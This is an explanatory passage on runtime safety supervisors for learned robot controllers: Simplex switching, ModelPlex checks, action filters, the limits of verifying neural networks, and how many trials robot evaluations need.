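The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. It has a main controller, which can be as complicated as its designers like, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes switching in both directions. In the corridor robot, each cycle would go like this:

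1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The decision module works out whether the backup could still keep the robot safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the motors get the proposed command. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.
4. Once the robot is safe and stable again, the decision module gives control back.

Step 2 needs a set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the robot safe forever. For the corridor robot, these are the states in which the free distance is at least the braking distance. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly shrink this set by the most that the state can change in one time step, and switch to the backup when the robot leaves the smaller set. If the corridor robot accelerates from 1 m/s for a tenth of a second, the difference between its free distance and its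 braking distance shrinks by at most 1.65 m/s, so this method adds 16.5 cm to the 25 cm braking distance. The total of 41.5 cm exceeds what the exact braking condition requires by less than a centimetre.

The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so it still holds if that controller has bugs, is trained on videos or is replaced every week. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller. The backup and the decision module must themselves run correctly, so if all three programs run on one computer and it freezes, the guarantee no longer holds.

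### Checking the model while the robot moves

The backup's proof also depends on its model of brakes and distances. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns such a model into tests that a robot can run on its own sensor readings. Suppose the corridor robot measures d and v, chooses the acceleration a, and measures d⁺ and v⁺ after t seconds. The tests are roughly these:

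- *Decision test*: a = −b, or else a = A and d ≥ S(v).
- *Motion test*: t ≤ ε, v⁺ = v + at ≥ 0, and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that ModelPlex derives the tests automatically and proves that the model's safety guarantees apply to the real system when it passes them. A test based on exact equations would fail at the slightest measurement error, so a usable model has to allow ranges of values, such as a range of braking strengths.

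If the decision test fails, the robot discards the command before acting on it and brakes instead. A failed motion test is more serious because the robot's motion has already departed from the model. On the mopped floor, for example, the robot might start braking at 1.1 m/s with 30.25 cm free. The model predicts 0.9 m/s after a tenth of a second, but the robot measures 0.95 m/s. It has detected that the floor is slippery and that the theorem doesn't apply, but it will still hit the box at 0.55 m/s. The alarm helps only if the robot can slow down before it reaches the next box.

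ModelPlex tests also differ from what a computer runs, because they use exact real numbers and processors round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a chain of tools that translates the tests into machine code and proves the translation correct.

### Changing a command instead of taking over

A Simplex switch is abrupt. With 38 cm free at 1 m/s, the decision module would reject full acceleration and the robot would brake, although the same arithmetic shows that it could safely hold its speed or accelerate at up to 0.53 m/s². An *action filter* instead replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) draws the same contrast between a switch and a filter that intervenes gradually.

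Borquez and colleagues also used their set of states from which a crash is unavoidable to build a filter. The filter checks where a proposed mode switch would put the robot, then checks the motor command that follows, and changes either one only when the robot would otherwise enter that set. They proved that the robot stays safe whatever the main controller outputs, as long as disturbances stay within the model's limits.

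They tested this filter in simulation. The experiments on their four-legged robot used a controller computed to be safe from the start, so they don't show that the filter can prevent a bad controller from acting unsafely on a real robot.

### A safe stop computed on the way

Both designs need a safe region worked out beforehand, which is difficult for a car in traffic or a group of drones. The alternative is to check one particular escape at a time, just before the robot needs it:

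1. While the robot carries out its current motion, the main controller proposes the next one.
2. A backup planner adds a manoeuvre that would bring the robot to a stop afterwards.
3. The computer calculates everywhere the robot could be during the motion and the stop, and everywhere the obstacles could be.
4. If these sets don't overlap, the robot carries out the motion and stores the stop. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that it stored in the previous cycle.

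If the robot starts from a standstill in a safe place, it always has a checked stop available. The backup planner needs no proof, because an unsafe stop fails the check. A calculation that takes too long also counts as a failure, because a search for a proof may never end.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that runtime checks can replace the usual advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The runtime calculation is feasible on real machines for simple sets, such as the boxes that Phillips and colleagues' drones compared in flight.

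What counts as a safe stop depends on the robot. A delivery robot can stand still in a corridor, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a legged robot in mid-leap cannot stop.

### Controllers too large to prove

Engineers would need a supervisor less if they could prove the main controller safe. They can prove a learned controller safe only when its network is small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition for tools that verify a neural network together with the machine it controls. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

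The largest system that any tool proved correct was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose neural-network controller had three layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each uncertain starting value was reduced to a hundredth of its original size. Most of the tools failed on a cart balancing a pole, which has only four variables, probably because its controller issues a new command every 20 milliseconds and the tools' approximations become less precise each time. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025.

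Cameras make verification much harder. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle using grayscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. The car's state has only two variables, distance and speed. Nobody can write down a formula for a camera, so a small generative network supplied the images. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe and found collisions in the other 3,464. Most of the collisions were unavoidable, because from about 32% of the starting states even full braking comes too late. The verification took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

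With colour images, the procedure settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, using a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. The original network uses *attention*, the core mechanism of large language models, and measured distances more than twice as accurately as the simpler one. However, in about ten hours, the procedure verified 10 cells with the original network, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

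Current robots use far larger networks. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one on a language model with 552 billion parameters and compared it with versions based on models with as few as 2 billion. The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 parameters, so even the smallest of these models is more than 200,000 times as large. Parameter count is a crude comparison, since the 552-billion-parameter model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time.

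*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the current challenges in verifying networks. Engineers can easily specify that a quadrotor must stay near a certain height, but they would have to define "plug in the charger" in terms of pixels and joint angles.

Large networks are also slow. On a real robot, ScaleVLA took a median of 384 milliseconds to produce each batch of actions. If the corridor robot could decide only that often, it would need 94 cm of free space at 1 m/s instead of 41 cm. With a separate supervisor running ten times a second, the robot doesn't need the extra space.

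Training networks on whole sets of states at once may also make them easier to verify. For one navigation task in the competition, the organisers supplied a network trained this way and an ordinary one. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. But both had only two layers of 64 neurons, so this doesn't make it feasible to verify a vision-language-action model.

### What the trials of learned robots show

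That leaves trials, and researchers usually run few of them. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, report that typical evaluations use fewer than 15 per task. (Robotics researchers call a learned controller a *policy*.)

In the main real-world test of ScaleVLA, a two-armed robot had to plug in a charger. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with ScaleVLA, compared with 4 of 10 with the 2-billion-parameter version. The improvement came mostly from aligning and inserting the plug, not from reaching for it. The result is encouraging, but the 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap, and two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time.

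Other evaluations are larger. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 trials per task for each method and gives an interval for every result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates what can be concluded from 20 and from 50 trials.

| Trials | Successes | What follows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (charger, ScaleVLA) | 9 | Success rate between 55% and 99.7% |
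| 10 (charger, smaller version) | 4 | Between 12% and 74% |
| 30 (assembling a gear) | 25 | Between 66.4% and 92.7% |
| 50 (example in *Physical AI*) | 38 | At least 64.1% |
| 20 (any task) | 20 | Failure rate at most 13.9% |
| 50 (any task) | 50 | Failure rate at most 5.8% |

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful evaluations. It reports 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and conditions, run by people who didn't know which policy they were testing. Training on many tasks helped a robot with a single one when the results were pooled, but 50 trials were often too few to tell whether it helped on individual tasks. Under normal conditions, the difference was statistically clear in two of three familiar real-world tasks. The team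 aimed for success rates near 50%, where 50 trials leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way, but the actual rates were often much higher or lower.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, a tester needs roughly 350 trials of each. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to compare policies with fewer trials.

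One way to reduce the number of trials is to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear, as in Wald's sequential test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores for partial progress, which carry more information than success or failure, and reports up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

Simulation can also replace some hardware trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Suppose a robot succeeds in 28 of 40 real trials and in 32 of 40 simulations of the same situations. The simulator overestimates the success rate by about 10 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 78% of 1,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 68%. The method also gives an interval that remains valid however inaccurate the simulator is, and it saved 20 to 25% of the hardware trials. According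 to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the method saves no trials when real and simulated outcomes are nearly unrelated.

Liao and colleagues instead use a statistical model to choose each trial. The model predicts the robot's score for every combination of object position, table height and camera viewpoint, and they pick the trial that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. They checked the method against 2,331 real trials on three tasks, where it typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. Because the method doesn't choose trials at random, the simple bounds in the table don't apply to its results.

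The number of trials can also mislead. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested, so fifty trials with five mugs give a sample of five.

If the robot has a supervisor, the trials should include it. Each time the supervisor overrides a learned controller, it may leave the robot in a position that never occurred in training, so a success rate measured without the supervisor may be too high.

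### The supervisor's own eyes

The most serious weakness of a proved supervisor is that it acts on measurements. In the braking condition, d is the distance to the box, but the robot has only a sensor's estimate of d. If that estimate comes from a neural network, the supervisor again depends on an unproved component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In its design, however, the monitor gets the state of the world partly from neural networks, so a person they fail to detect would also be missing from the monitor's data.

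Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the supervisor its own simple sensor. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a box without recognising it, and the proof can allow for a limited error in that distance. The main controller must not be able to switch off this sensor, the way RHINO's navigation plans switched off the sonars. These measures don't help if the laser fails to detect a glass door, because every reading would agree with the model until the robot hit the glass.

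Proving the camera-based part directly doesn't close the gap either. Akinwande and colleagues prove a guarantee for the generated images, but they acknowledge that no formal result connects those images to the ones a real camera would produce.

### Safe but useless

A strict supervisor can make a robot almost useless. If people may walk towards the corridor robot at 1.4 m/s, the rule for moving obstacles lets it accelerate with somebody 60 cm away only if it is travelling below 0.4 m/s. It can't set off at all when somebody is 20 cm away, so it would hardly move in a crowded corridor.

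Robot arms have a different problem because they have to touch things. A supervisor that kept ScaleVLA's gripper at a distance from every object would prevent it from plugging in the charger. The supervisor would have to limit speed or force instead, so it would need a model of contact, which is much harder to get right than a model of braking.

Some of the excess caution comes from how the backup controller's safe region is certified. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a Simplex system lets the main controller act freely only within that region. If the region is smaller than it could be, the backup takes over unnecessarily. Their mobile robots have several backup controllers, and the system builds the safe region for the current situation while it runs. The system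 stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

Better calculations can enlarge the certified region only until every state left outside it is actually dangerous. To enlarge it further, someone has to accept a small risk, for example by assuming that people won't walk straight into a robot they can see.

### The wrong letter in the right room

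In one of the TRI team's simulated tasks, a robot had to turn a cup upside down, but in 89 of 200 runs it never moved from its starting position. A supervisor that only prevents collisions would not have corrected any of these failures, or most of RHINO's flaws.

A supervisor can prevent some flaws other than collisions. "Don't enter the office before the kitchen" is a safety property, so a monitor can block the step through the office door. Serbinowska and colleagues' tool BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees, can also generate such monitors and verify them. But blocking the step leaves the robot in the corridor, and the main controller still has to get it to the kitchen.

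Picking up the wrong object is harder to prevent, because the monitor would have to identify the right one. If the robot misreads the name on an envelope, a monitor that relies on the same reading will allow the delivery.

A monitor could also predict failure from the robot's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the task as warning, as early as possible in a run, that the policy will fail if it continues. The controllers it considers plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If those plans keep contradicting each other, the policy could be about to fail. Such a detector will miss some failures and raise some false alarms, so engineers have to judge it by trials, as they do the controller.

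A warning is useful only if the robot can still switch to a better action. A robot that is unsure which of two letters to pick up can stop and ask for help, but no backup controller can undo the delivery once it has handed a confidential letter to the wrong person.
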